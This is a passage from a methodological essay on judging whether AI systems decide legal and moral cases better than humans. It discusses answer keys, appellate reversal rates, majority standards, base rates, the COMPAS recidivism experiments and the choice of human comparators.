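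Legal rules allow for much wider disagreement. In a 2023 U.S. Supreme Court case, Justice Amy Coney Barrett imagined a parent who hands a babysitter a credit card and tells her to make sure the kids have fun. The babysitter takes them on a two-day, overnight trip to an amusement park. Barrett thought it was common sense that the parent had not authorized the trip. Hasday cites a survey in which only 8% of non-lawyers thought the babysitter had broken the rule. A system that shared most people's reading would do badly if Barrett wrote the answer key, but would outscore her if the public wrote it.

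An answer key is defensible where competent readers, working separately and without seeing any system's answers, reach the same result. Where they disagree, a decider scores higher by interpreting rules the way the key's author does. A system that reads rules literally can then outscore a judge who considers their purpose, simply because the lawyer who wrote the key also reads rules literally.

### Reversal by a higher court

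Hasday proposes a test for the many disputes where decisions cannot be checked against an outcome or an undisputed rule. He would place AI judges and human judges at the same level of a court system, assign cases to them at random, and count how often the court above agrees with each group. The former federal appeals judge Richard Posner has similarly written that a reversal rate can be an important measure of a judge's performance. Hasday limits the test to decisions made on a written record, such as a motion to dismiss a lawsuit, because an appeals court cannot check an impression that a trial judge formed by watching a witness. He adds a second measure, the rate at which losing parties appeal, since they are more likely to pay for an appeal when the decision was bad.

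His example is the U.S. immigration system. About 650 immigration judges hear cases, and the 23 members of the Board of Immigration Appeals review their decisions, usually one member at a time. Each member has to decide at least 1,300 appeals a year, or about five per working day. About a quarter of the Board's decisions go on to a federal court of appeals, which has to hear every appeal within its jurisdiction. In 2005 one of these courts reported reversing the Board, in whole or in part, in 40% of the appeals from the Board it had decided over the previous year.

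The Board plainly had problems, but 40% is not its error rate, because people choose which decisions to appeal. If a quarter of all decisions reach the court and it reverses 40% of those, it reverses 10% of the total. About the other 75% of decisions, which nobody appealed, the figure says nothing. (The two numbers come from different years and the second from a single court, so this is only a rough illustration.)

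Selective appeals can also make the worse judge look better. In the invented example below, the higher court is always right, and the AI judge makes 50% more mistakes than the human. But losing parties distrust the AI, so they appeal many of its correct decisions too.

| | Human judge | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong decisions | 100 | 150 |
| Wrong decisions appealed | 80 | 120 |
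| Right decisions appealed | 80 | 480 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 50% | 20% |
| Share of decisions appealed | 16% | 60% |

The AI judge looks far better than humans when measured by the share of appeals that succeed, but far worse when measured by the share of decisions appealed. Neither figure shows the actual error rates, which are 15% for the AI and 10% for humans. Randomly assigning cases doesn't solve this, because the distortion arises later, when the losers decide whether to appeal.

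Hasday acknowledges that appealed cases are unusual. He notes that the U.S. Supreme Court reviews only about 0.1% of federal appeals court decisions, and he proposes that the higher court review a random sample. In the immigration system, the Attorney General could promote some Board members to a new reviewing court, fill their old seats with AI judges, and have the new court review randomly chosen decisions by the AI judges and the remaining human members. This would address the selection problem, provided the reviewers didn't know which decisions came from a machine.

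A random sample doesn't settle whether the higher court is right. Hasday relies on Justice Robert Jackson's 1953 remark that the Supreme Court's members are "infallible only because we are final", which he takes to mean that a legal system treats its top court's rulings as correct, whatever their philosophical merits. This is a fair account of who wins a lawsuit, but as a measure of judging it defines "correct" as "what the reviewers will do". The right answer to a case can then change when a reviewer retires.

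Hasday, for example, would exclude cases in which the higher court openly overrules a precedent, because the lower judge was right to follow it. But he would keep cases in which critics think the higher court quietly ignored a precedent, because that court has final authority over what its precedents cover. In those cases, a judge who followed the precedent would lose a point, and a system that predicted the departure would gain one.

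On many questions an appeals court reviews deferentially, asking only whether the first judge stayed within a permitted range, so it could uphold either of two opposite decisions. This difficulty matters most in value-laden cases, where the law tends to leave judges the most room. The trial judge's decision to let Foy's refusal stand doesn't show that releasing him would have been a mistake.

A low reversal rate is good evidence that the system's decisions hold up better on review than human judges' decisions, if the reviewers see a random sample and decide each case afresh on the same record. This is useful in a court system where lower judges are supposed to follow higher ones. Whether the decisions are better depends on the reviewers, and no one reviews the decisions of the highest court.

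### The majority of peers

An evaluator can also define the correct decision as the one most qualified judges would have made. Hasday's process path is based on this idea. He imagines a system that predicts how every judge on a court would rule on a motion and then issues the majority's decision. He argues that it would be more accurate than a single judge, based on a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785.

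Condorcet's jury theorem applies to votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If voters make mistakes independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the (odd) number of voters grows, and its chance approaches 100%.

If three judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, all three are right in 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2% of cases, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 38.4%. The majority is therefore right in 89.6% of cases, nearly ten percentage points more than any one judge. With five such judges, the majority is right in 94.2% of cases.

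If that three-judge majority is the standard of correctness, a flawless system scores 89.6%, because it disagrees with the majority whenever the majority is wrong, while a system that copies the majority, including its mistakes, scores 100%.

| Decider | Actually right | Agrees with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Flawless system | 100% | 89.6% |
| Copy of the majority | 89.6% | 100% |
| One of the three judges | 80% | 84% |
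| A fourth judge, equally good and independent | 80% | 73.8% |

The last two rows show a smaller problem. A panel member scores ten points higher than an equally good outsider because the member's own vote helped make the majority. A fair test would score each human against a majority calculated without that person's vote.

A high rate of agreement with the panel's majority can support the claim that a system is better than a single judge, which is what Hasday wants from it, but it can never show that the system is better than the panel. With this panel, a system that agrees with the majority in 95% of cases is right in 84.6% to 94.6% of them, depending on which side is wrong when they differ. Any agreement rate above 90.4% guarantees that the system is right more often than a single judge. But a rate above 89.6% is possible only if the system shares some of the panel's mistakes. At exactly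 89.6%, the system could be right every time or only 79.2% of the time. Someone who keeps tuning a system to raise its agreement rate will eventually be teaching it the panel's errors. Outside an invented example, nobody knows at what agreement rate this begins, because nobody knows how often the panel is right.

The same reasoning applies to higher courts, expert raters and any other standard based on fallible human verdicts. To tell whether a system is better than the judges or merely different, an evaluator has to examine the cases where they disagree and find other evidence about which verdict was right.

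The theorem's assumptions can also fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that voters who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes, because they share evidence, training and ways of thinking. Suppose a misleading document fools all three judges in 10% of cases, and their errors in the rest are independent. If each judge is still right 80% of the time overall, the majority is right in 86.9% of cases instead of 89.6%. Adding judges helps a little, but no number of them can raise the majority's accuracy above 90%. If judges are more often wrong than right about some type of case, voting can lower accuracy. Three judges who are each right 40% of the time, with independent errors, have a majority that is right 35.2% of the time.

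Hasday accordingly limits his proposal to choices between two options, where a defined set of equally qualified judges decide independently and each is equally likely to get the case. He thinks a motion to dismiss in a federal trial court meets these conditions. Even there, the majority can be hard to identify, because a system predicts votes only as probabilities. In his example, judges A and B each have a two-thirds chance of granting a motion, and judge C is certain to deny it. Counting each judge's more likely vote gives a 2–1 majority for granting it. But if their votes are independent, A and B would both vote to grant it in only four cases out of nine, so a real vote would more often go against the motion.

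Peers' verdicts can also easily lose their independence from a system once it is in use. The U.S. Sentencing Guidelines drew largely on past practice, using an analysis of 10,000 cases. Judges now have to start from the Guidelines' ranges, so nobody can observe what the typical sentence would be without them. An evaluator who plans to use peers as the standard should collect their verdicts before any of them has seen the system's output.

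For value-laden cases, the theorem's more basic condition is that a correct answer exists independently of the vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that norms a society had already settled on could supply that answer, so the condition does not require mysterious moral truths. It adds that in politics the trouble is often that the question is ambiguous. Parole has a similar ambiguity. If one commissioner asks whether Foy is dangerous and two ask whether he has served enough time for what he did, a 2–1 vote combines answers to two different questions. A bigger panel would give a more precise estimate of what commissioners tend to care about, but it would get closer to the right decision only if there is one and the commissioners are better than chance at identifying it.

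When people share a standard, or when the aim is to treat like cases alike, the majority view is a sensible measure of correctness. A defendant can reasonably object to a sentence that nine judges in ten would not have imposed. But a majority standard always counts justified dissent as wrong, whether it comes from a person or a machine.

### Expert ratings and the credentials problem

The remaining option is to have experts rate verdicts and the reasons for them, as in the law professor Eugene Volokh's proposal to have a panel judge how persuasive AI opinions are. Ratings can cover cases that no outcome or rule settles. But somebody has to choose the experts, and Hasday objects that Americans have often disagreed about who the real experts are.

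The objection is more fundamental for moral questions, as the Princeton philosopher Sarah McGrath explained to Pierson and Gibert in *Sarah McGrath: Are there moral experts?*, an episode of their bioethics podcast. You can find out which of two weather forecasters is more reliable without knowing any meteorology, because you can go outside and see whether it is raining. You can also tell a good shoemaker by whether the shoes last. McGrath's moral example is Peter Singer, a utilitarian who holds that the capacity to suffer gives a being moral status, and Christine Korsgaard, a follower of Kant who often reaches different conclusions. We have no similar independent way to check which of them is right, so we can only use our own moral judgment, which is what we were hoping to improve on.

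The philosopher Michael Cholbi calls this the credentials problem. People who need a moral expert because their own judgment is bad will tend to pick somebody who shares their mistakes, and those whose judgment is good enough to recognize an expert have little need of one. Cholbi's later *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* (2018) argues that moral expertise consists at least partly in knowing the correct or best moral theory. If so, an evaluator would have to settle which theory that is before choosing the raters.

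Academic qualifications do not solve the problem. Singer listed five marks of a moral expert: sound reasoning, some understanding of moral concepts, knowledge of the main ethical theories, command of the relevant facts, and time to think. McGrath replies that an undergraduate who paid attention in an introductory course would have most of these, and that philosophy professors who have all of them still disagree about nearly everything. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries, found that the vast majority believe in moral expertise but differ on what it consists of. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a review posted on a forum for effective altruists, reports some evidence, though not strong, that moral judgments shift with irrelevant details such as the order in which people read the dilemmas.

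McGrath believes that moral questions have right answers and that some people are probably better than others at finding them. She thinks the difficulty is one of degree, because feedback on moral judgments is scarce and indirect rather than absent. Unrest in a society, for instance, may be a sign that its arrangements are unjust. At least three methods can provide some evidence about a decider's moral reliability, and each supports a different claim.

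**Agreed clear cases.** Some moral questions are not in serious doubt. In *Where Does Moral Knowledge Come From?*, a discussion of McGrath's work, Kornblith considers the point that people know rape is wrong without first checking whether the belief fits their general principles. An evaluator can test a system on a set of such cases. A system that fails them is unfit to judge harder ones, but passing shows only that it makes no gross errors. It can't show that the system judges better than humans, because ordinary people also get nearly all of these cases right. If they score 98 out of 100, a system can lead by at most two. Success on clear cases also doesn't guarantee success on close ones, where people disagree because considerations they all accept support different answers.

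**Later reflection.** McGrath suggests using a kind of track record. If you and I have often disagreed, and after more thought and experience I have usually come around to your view, I have some reason to trust you over myself in our current disagreements. The same method could work across generations. Jeremy Bentham took animal suffering seriously, and John Stuart Mill argued for women's rights, well before most people did. When Pierson asked whether utilitarians' record on such issues is evidence that they are right about other things, McGrath accepted that it counts in their favor, but said one would also have to compare the records of rival schools.

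An evaluator could try this on a small scale by recording judges' verdicts, noting where a system disagrees, and asking the judges again a year later. If only two verdicts are possible, any judge who changes their mind in a case of disagreement moves to the system's side, so a 20% reversal rate in those cases might be just noise. The evaluator should compare that rate with how often judges reverse themselves in equally close cases where the system had agreed with them. It would help if the judges had not read the system's arguments, since otherwise the test might reward persuasion. People can also change their minds for reasons that have little to do with argument. McGrath thinks American opinion on same-sex couples shifted quickly in the 1990s largely because public figures whom people already liked came out as gay. Most people now regard that change as progress, but the same process could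 presumably spread a mistake.

If the pattern holds up under these checks, the evaluator can claim that the system predicts what these judges come to think on reflection. This is closer to showing that the system judges better than agreement with their first verdicts would be, because the judges have endorsed the correction. But the claim is still about better decisions by these judges' own standards, and people with different starting values might reflect just as carefully and reach different conclusions.

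**Coherence.** An evaluator can also check whether a decider's verdicts fit together and fit its stated principles. Suppose a system grants parole to one prisoner and refuses another, and they differ only in a way that the system classifies as irrelevant. At least one of those decisions is wrong by the system's own standards, even if the evaluator can't tell which. Incoherence is therefore good evidence of error, but coherence is much weaker evidence of correctness, because a consistent set of views can still be wrong. Singer and Korsgaard have each spent a career making their views consistent, and where they contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong. If a system beats human judges on this measure, that shows only that it contradicts itself less than they do.

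## Selecting the cases and accounting for base rates

An evaluator can score each verdict against a standard of correctness, but the overall result also depends on which cases are in the test. A system can beat a group of judges on one set of cases and lose to them on another, even if neither has become better or worse at judging.

### Drawing from the full caseload

The safest starting point is a list of every case the superiority claim covers. For a claim about New York parole, this would be every hearing the board held over some period, including those that took five minutes. The evaluator then draws cases from the list at random. An evaluator who instead picks cases with complete files, or cases that look interesting, can only support a claim about cases like those.

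A purely random draw may contain too few difficult cases to support conclusions about them. The usual solution is to divide the list into groups, called strata, draw a set number from each, and weight the results by each group's share of the full list. For example, if a tribunal handles 9,000 routine cases and 1,000 hard ones a year, an evaluator could draw 200 of each, then weight the routine results at 90% and the hard ones at 10%.

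| | Routine cases correct | Hard cases correct | Sample as drawn | Weighted to the caseload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | 98% | 60% | 79% | 94.2% |
| Humans | 96% | 75% | 85.5% | 93.9% |

The humans lead by 6.5 points in the sample as drawn, while the system leads by 0.3 points after weighting. The weighted figure is the right one for a claim about the whole caseload. But it doesn't show the humans' large lead on hard cases, and a tribunal that knew about this lead might give the system only the routine ones. The evaluator should therefore report the results for each group as well as the weighted total. Separate results are especially important for value-laden work, because the hard group probably contains most of the real conflicts between values, and a system could lead overall because of cases that needed little judgment.

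Evaluators need a definition of a "hard" case that doesn't depend on the test results. If they call a case hard because the human judges got it wrong, the humans will score zero on hard cases whatever their ability. Better signs of difficulty would be the length of the original hearing or disagreement among reviewers who take no other part in the test.

A language model's training text may also include published rulings on the test cases or news reports about them, so the model may be recalling outcomes instead of judging the cases. Suppose 30% of the test cases were in a model's training text and it gets all of those right, but it gets only 70% of unfamiliar cases right. It will score 79% and appear to beat judges who score 75%, yet it will do worse than them on next year's cases. The best protection is to use cases that courts decided after the model's training data ends, and to turn off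 web search during the test. Changing names and dates is less effective, because unusual facts can still identify a case.

### Why tried cases are a poor sample

Priest and Klein (1984) argued in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* that tried cases are not a representative sample of disputes, because the parties choose which disputes to settle. Tried cases are still tempting to use because they come with a verdict and often a written opinion.

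In Priest and Klein's model, a trial normally costs more than a settlement, so the parties go to trial only if the plaintiff is sufficiently more optimistic than the defendant. Let *P* be the plaintiff's estimate of the chance that the plaintiff will win, and *Q* the defendant's estimate of the same chance. Let *J* be the amount at stake, and let *C* and *S* be the two sides' combined costs of a trial and of a settlement. The case goes to trial if

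*P* − *Q* > (*C* − *S*) / *J*.

If $100,000 is at stake and a trial would cost the two sides $20,000 more than settling, they will go to trial only if the plaintiff's estimate of the chance that the plaintiff wins is more than 20 percentage points higher than the defendant's. Gaps that large arise mostly in close cases. Klerman and Lee give an example in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, in which the defendant thinks the facts are somewhat better for the defense than the plaintiff does. If the plaintiff thinks the case is exactly borderline, the plaintiff's estimate is 50% and the defendant's is 16%, and the 34-point gap leads to a trial. If both sides think the claim is weak, the same disagreement about the facts produces estimates of 2.2% and 0.1%, and they settle.

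Priest and Klein also predicted, more famously, that plaintiffs would win about half of all trials under certain conditions. Klerman and Lee report only modest support for this, but say the evidence has largely confirmed the basic point that tried cases are not representative of all disputes. In one study, experts reviewed the files of settled and tried medical malpractice claims. Of the claims in which they found a medical error, 10% went to trial, compared with 23% of those in which they found none. If half of all claims involved an error, only about 30% of the tried claims would. A system that favored doctors would then look better on tried claims than on all claims.

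No standard correction can fix this, because the size and direction of the selection vary. For a time in the thirteenth century, judges in private criminal prosecutions took a jury verdict even when the parties had settled. The rate of guilty verdicts in tried cases differed from the rate in settled ones by more than a factor of two. In New York lawsuits where lawyers were paid a share of the winnings, settlements were worth almost exactly as much as trials on average. The mix of cases can also change over time. Siegelman and Donohue (1995), in *The Selection of Employment Discrimination Disputes for Litigation*, found that cases filed during recessions were more likely to settle, and that plaintiffs were less likely to win them.

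Publication narrows the selection further, because courts tend to publish decisions that add something to the law. Published decisions are also the most likely to be in a language model's training data.

Tried cases are the right sample for a claim that covers only trials. But the system could change which disputes reach trial once a court adopts it. If both sides can predict its verdicts well, their estimates of the outcome will move closer together, and under Priest and Klein's model more disputes will settle.

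### Base rates and balanced samples

Selecting tried malpractice claims changes the *base rate*, which is how often the condition being judged occurs in the whole set of cases. In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, Meehl and Rosen (1955) argued that a psychological test is efficient only if it allows more correct decisions than the base rate alone would. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, they had also noticed that their colleagues tended to confuse the chance that a person with a condition shows a certain sign with the chance that a person who shows the sign has the condition.

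An invented example shows how much the base rate can matter. A system and a group of humans try to predict which defendants will commit a violent crime if released. The system flags 80% of those who will (the positives) and clears 80% of those who won't (the negatives). The humans flag 60% of the positives and clear 90% of the negatives.

| | System | Humans | Always "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when 50% are positive | 80% | 75% | 50% |
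| Accuracy when 10% are positive | 80% | 87% | 90% |
| Misses per 1,000 cases when 10% are positive | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| False alarms per 1,000 cases when 10% are positive | 180 | 90 | 0 |

In a balanced sample, the system is five percentage points more accurate than the humans. In a caseload with 10% positives, it is seven points less accurate, because most cases are negative and the humans clear more of those correctly. With these catch and clear rates, the system is more accurate only if more than a third of the cases are positive. When 10% are positive, both are less accurate than a rule that marks every case negative without examining it.

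Balanced samples are useful when positives are rare, because an evaluator may need extra ones to measure how often each side catches them. The evaluator can then recalculate accuracy for the real base rate, assuming that each side would catch positives and clear negatives at the same rates in the real caseload. This assumption holds for a fixed formula if the real positives and negatives are similar to those in the test. It may not hold for people, who may learn to say "yes" less often when they see mostly negatives.

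The base rate also affects how far anyone can trust a warning. Out of 1,000 cases with 100 positives, the system flags 260 people and is right about 80 of them, or 31%. The humans flag 150 and are right about 60, or 40%. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, analyzes such warnings with the likelihood ratio, which is the share of positives flagged divided by the share of negatives flagged. It is 4 for the system and 6 for the humans. If the base rate is *b*, at least half of the flags are correct only if the likelihood ratio is at least

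(1 − *b*) / *b*.

For a flag to be right half the time, the likelihood ratio must be 9 at a base rate of 10%, 19 at 5% and about 32 at 3%. In most U.S. jurisdictions, 2% to 5% of defendants are arrested for a violent felony while awaiting trial, and Pollanen estimates that current tools have likelihood ratios of about 2 to 6. At a 3% base rate, even a ratio of 6 means that about five flags in six are wrong. This limit applies equally to human judgment, so it doesn't show that either side is better. A system could predict rare violence better than judges do and still be wrong about most of the people it flags.

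### How many false alarms is a miss worth?

Accuracy gives equal weight to a miss (here, a mistaken release) and a false alarm (a mistaken detention), which few people would accept for bail.

When 10% of cases are positive, the system makes 20 fewer misses and 90 more false alarms than the humans per 1,000 cases. It is therefore better only if a miss is more than 4.5 times as bad as a false alarm (90/20). A full comparison also includes two rules that take no skill.

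| One miss counts for | Lowest total cost |
|---|---|
| Less than 1.5 false alarms | Always "no" |
| 1.5 to 4.5 false alarms | Humans |
| 4.5 to 36 false alarms | System |
| More than 36 false alarms | Always "yes" |

These limits also depend on the base rate. If only 5% of the cases were positive, the system would beat the humans only if a miss were more than 9.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

Like the threshold for detention, this ratio is a value judgment that more data can't settle. An evaluator who picks it after seeing the results can make either side win. To avoid this, an evaluator can take the ratio from a statute or from whoever is responsible for the decisions and fix it in advance, or report the winner across a range of ratios, as the table does.

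Asking the public may not produce a ratio either. In *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring*, a survey that also covered recidivism prediction, respondents thought the algorithms were more accurate than they are, and wanted even fewer errors than they believed the algorithms made. But a person who wants fewer misses and fewer false alarms hasn't said how many of one they would accept to avoid one of the other, so a useful survey would have to make respondents trade one against the other.

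Some of the difference between the system and the humans may also come from the system using a lower threshold, not from skill. By the formula for bail thresholds, someone who considers a miss as bad as 4.5 false alarms should detain anyone whose risk is above 1/5.5, or about 18%. If the system produces a risk score, the evaluator can raise its cutoff until it clears 90% of negatives, as the humans do. Assuming that the scores of positives and negatives follow bell curves of equal width, the system would then catch about 66% of positives, compared with the humans' 60%. It would therefore do better than the humans however many false alarms a miss counts as. Where possible, an evaluator should match the two sides on one kind of error and then compare them on the other.

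### Lay people against COMPAS

Two well-known experiments show how the choice of cases affected a comparison. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, compared COMPAS, the tool that gave Foy his low risk scores, with people who had little or no expertise in criminal justice. They randomly chose 1,000 defendants from a public dataset of 7,214 in Broward County, Florida, and recruited 400 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each participant read 50 short descriptions giving a defendant's sex, age, current charge and number of earlier offenses, and predicted whether the defendant would commit another crime within two years. After each answer, participants learned whether they were right.

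Participants were right 62% of the time on average, compared with 65% for COMPAS. When 20 people judged the same defendant and the majority decided, accuracy rose to 67%. A formula with two inputs did nearly as well as COMPAS, which uses 137. Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) identifies the two inputs as age and number of prior convictions. Dressel and Farid concluded that their results "cast significant doubt on the entire effort of algorithmic recidivism prediction".

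The defendants were chosen at random from the dataset, but the sample was almost balanced because 48% of them were arrested again within two years. The tie also hid differences in the types of error. Tan, Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions*, reanalyzed the results using the combined judgment of the 20 participants. This crowd caught 68% of the reoffenders, compared with 62% for COMPAS, but cleared only 64% of the others, compared with 69%. Per 1,000 defendants, the crowd had about 29 fewer misses and 26 more false alarms. The two performed equally well only if both errors are considered about equally bad. If a miss is considered three times as bad as a false alarm, the crowd did better.

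Tan and colleagues also separated the easy cases from the rest. The crowd and COMPAS were both right about 49% of the defendants. Most of these were people of about 30 with many prior offenses who reoffended, or people of about 40 with almost none who didn't. Both were wrong about 19%. They disagreed about the remaining 32%, and each was right in about half of those cases. Both relied heavily on age and criminal record, which did little to distinguish the difficult cases from one another.

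Bansak (2018), in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, objected to scoring everyone at a fixed cutoff of 50%. A court may want a lower cutoff for serious violence or have a third option, such as supervised release, and in either case it needs reliable probabilities. Bansak treated the share of participants who predicted a new crime as the crowd's probability. These probabilities were too extreme and matched actual reoffending rates less well than the probabilities from two statistical models that used the same facts.

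Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, then repeated the experiment under varied conditions. They collected 32,250 predictions from 645 people, using four sets of cases. Two sets contained Dressel and Farid's 1,000 defendants, once with any new arrest as the outcome and once with only arrests for violent crime. The other two sets, with base rates of 29% and 9%, came from other states that used a different risk tool, the LSI-R. Participants now gave a probability, which Lin and colleagues converted to a yes or no using a 50% cutoff. Roughly half the participants, chosen at random, received feedback after each answer. For the LSI-R cases, some participants saw descriptions with ten additional risk factors, such as employment and substance use.

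For Dressel and Farid's defendants, changing the outcome made a great difference.

| Outcome | Base rate | People with feedback | People without feedback | COMPAS | Always "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any new arrest | 48% | 64% | 62% | 65% | 52% |
| Arrest for violent crime | 11% | 83% | 60% | 89% | 89% |

The first row reproduces the original tie. In the second row, COMPAS leads the people without feedback by 29 points, although it does no better than a rule that always predicts no violence. Most of its lead reflects the participants' tendency to expect too much violence. In every 100 cases they made 40 errors, of which at most 11 could have been misses, so at least 29 were false alarms. They don't seem to have been deliberately erring on the side of caution, because Lin and colleagues repeatedly told them the base rate and paid a bonus based on the Brier score, which rewards people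 for stating the risk they actually believe.

Accuracy alone therefore can't show whether COMPAS helped predict violence. Lin and colleagues also measured how well people and the tools ranked defendants by risk. In the LSI-R cases with a 9% base rate, the half of defendants that participants considered riskiest after reading the fuller descriptions included 58% of those who later reoffended, compared with 50% expected by chance. The figure was 74% for the LSI-R and 80% for Lin and colleagues' own statistical model. With the short descriptions, people without feedback ranked defendants about as well as the tools did. The additional facts improved the statistical model's rankings but barely improved people's.

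These results support the tools more strongly on ranking than on accuracy. They provide less evidence about the effect of the base rate itself. Lin and colleagues randomly assigned feedback and information but not the base rate, which varied only because the outcomes and places did. Violent crime is rarer than crime in general, and it may also be harder to predict for other reasons.

Both sides made reasonable arguments about feedback. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, argued that telling participants whether they were right after every answer amounted to training that judges rarely get. Dressel and Farid replied in Scientific American's *Will Past Criminals Reoffend?* that judges and parole boards have experience that people on Mechanical Turk lack. But judges learn little about risk from years of making decisions if they never find out what happened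 afterward. Only a test on actual judges could show how much their experience helps.

The Broward County dataset, including the outcomes, has been public since 2016, so a language model used to repeat the experiment may have been trained on it.

### Tidy descriptions and real files

Even the fuller descriptions were much cleaner than a court file, because Lin and colleagues had made sure that every fact was consistent and relevant to risk. They raised this objection to Dressel and Farid's experiment and admitted that it also applied to their own. Real decision-makers also read presentence reports and statements from lawyers and victims, and they see how the defendant behaves in court. Much of this information is contradictory or irrelevant to risk. Holsinger and colleagues list further examples, including family structure, self-esteem, veteran status and finances. They cite research showing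 that people predict violence much better when given a checklist of relevant factors, which is close to what the short descriptions provided.

If so, such experiments make unaided human judgment look better than it is, and the tools' lead would be larger with real files. Lin and colleagues expected this, but their experiments didn't test it. Such experiments could also make human judgment look worse than it is, because a tidy description removes any of Meehl's "broken legs" along with the distracting details.

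In a value-laden case, whoever writes the description also does part of the judging. Someone summarizing Foy's case could mention his low risk scores, his remorse and his clean disciplinary record since 2010, and say only that he was convicted of a shooting. Someone else could describe how the victim has lived since the shooting left her paralyzed. Both summaries would be accurate, but they would probably lead many readers to different verdicts. Doing well on such summaries shows that a system can weigh considerations somebody else selected, but not that it can find them in several hundred pages or ignore the rest. This is also a reason to include irrelevant details in tests of moral judgment.

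The most direct solution is to give both the system and the humans the original file. This is slow, since a judge who can decide 50 short descriptions in an afternoon might get through only two or three full files. A faster design uses full files for a random subset of the cases and, for the rest, summaries written by people who don't know either side's verdicts. If the system's lead is about the same in both groups, the evaluator has some reason to trust the results from the summaries. If the lead shrinks or disappears with full files, the evaluator can claim only that the system is better at deciding cases after somebody has summarized them.

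## Choosing the human comparator and the statistical test

The *human comparator* is the particular group of people, working under particular conditions, that an evaluator compares the system with. Changing it can reverse a result. In Dressel and Farid's experiment, COMPAS was more accurate than the average participant but less accurate than the majority vote of 20 participants.

| Comparator | Where it fits | What remains unknown if the system wins |
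|---|---|---|
| Lay people | Decisions that lay people make, as on a jury | Whether professionals would have won |
| Students | Early trials, when professionals cost too much | Whether experience would have closed the gap |
| Average professional | Replacing a whole group of deciders | Whether the better members of the group still beat the system |
| Best professional | Work that goes to top specialists | Whether the best person's lapses under a normal workload explain the result |
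| Deliberating panel | Decisions that panels make now | Whether a differently composed panel would have won |
| Professional using the tool | Systems that could advise instead of deciding | Whether another way of combining the two would do better |

### The average of those to be replaced

Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, argues for comparing a system with the average of the people it would actually replace, a test he calls the "Ordinary Schlub Criterion". He illustrates it with the American folk story of John Henry, who out-hammers a steam drill in a contest at a railroad tunnel. Volokh considers the victory practically pointless because the railroad couldn't hire a whole team of John Henrys and only needed a drill that beat the workers it could hire.

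In Volokh's version of the contest, a program and perhaps ten average performers carry out the same ten tasks. If nobody can measure the results objectively, a panel of experts rates them without knowing which came from the program. For legal opinions, Volokh would have the panel rate persuasiveness. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average performer.

Who counts as an average human for the comparison depends on the job. A company with billions at stake in a deal may hire first-rate translators, so a program has to match them rather than translators in general. Likewise, Volokh would compare an AI Supreme Court justice with the usual candidates for that court, who are mostly experienced appeals judges.

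The human average is the right comparator when deciding whether to replace everybody, but it can hide a better option. Suppose a court has ten judges with similar caseloads. Eight are right 80% of the time and two are right 50% of the time, so the average is 74%. Replacing all ten with a system that is right 76% of the time would reduce errors per 1,000 cases from 260 to 240. But the system is worse than eight of the judges, and if it took over only the two weak judges' cases, errors would fall to 208. An evaluator should therefore report how many judges the system beats, as well as whether it beats their average.

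Volokh's pass mark is also too low to support a claim of superiority. A program passes if it ties with the average performer, and he concludes only that such a program is an adequate substitute. He does say that a program that is cheaper and at least as effective would be clearly superior, but that judgment depends partly on price.

### Panels and professionals with the tool

Where a panel now makes the decision, as in most appeals courts, Volokh's reasoning makes the panel the comparator. This can raise the bar considerably. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a review of research on grading legal exams, describes a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The reliability of one professor's grades was .58, while the reliability of the average of all 17 was .96. (Reliability is roughly the share of the variation in grades that comes from differences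 between the essays and not from who graded them.)

A standard formula connects the two figures. If one grader's reliability is *r*, the average of *k* independent graders has a reliability of

*k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*).

With *r* = .58, the average of three graders' grades would have a reliability of .81. A system as reliable as a typical professor would therefore be much less reliable than a committee of three. But the formula applies only when independent grades are averaged. Members of a deliberating panel hear one another's arguments, which can correct a mistake or spread it, so the panels in a test should deliberate as real ones do.

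When the system could advise a human instead of replacing one, the relevant comparator is a professional who uses it. Experts who could adjust a formula's answer have tended to do worse than the formula alone, but there are other ways to combine people and machines. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares people working alone, people who receive AI advice, and a hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and the AI decide independently and a second person breaks any tie.

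Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, each person is right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. The first person and the AI are both right in 60% of cases and disagree in 35%. The second person decides those disagreements and gets three-quarters of them right, so the tree is right in about 86% of cases. It would be true that the AI beats a single person by five points, but a court that therefore removed the humans would be right about six points less often than one that used the tree.

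### Giving both sides a fair test

Cowley, Natter and colleagues noted in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (2022) that machine learning researchers had no standard way of measuring human performance for comparison with machines. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), a critique of tests of language understanding, concluded that claims of superhuman performance were "not adequately grounded". It recommends training and paying human participants properly, to match the effort that goes into improving the systems. It also recommends reporting how many people took part, what guidelines they followed, and whether the human score is an average or a majority vote.

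*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of AI models, adds the participants' qualifications, how researchers recruited them and what resources they had. It also calls for reporting any differences between the human and AI tests, and for an explanation if there is no human comparison.

For value-laden cases, four conditions need particular care.

The judges and the system should get the same file and the same access to legal sources. How they receive this material can matter too. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites Firestone's argument that the way researchers administer a task to people and machines can obscure what each can do. For example, a judge who has to read a 60-page file in a small survey window may miss a fact for reasons unrelated to judgment.

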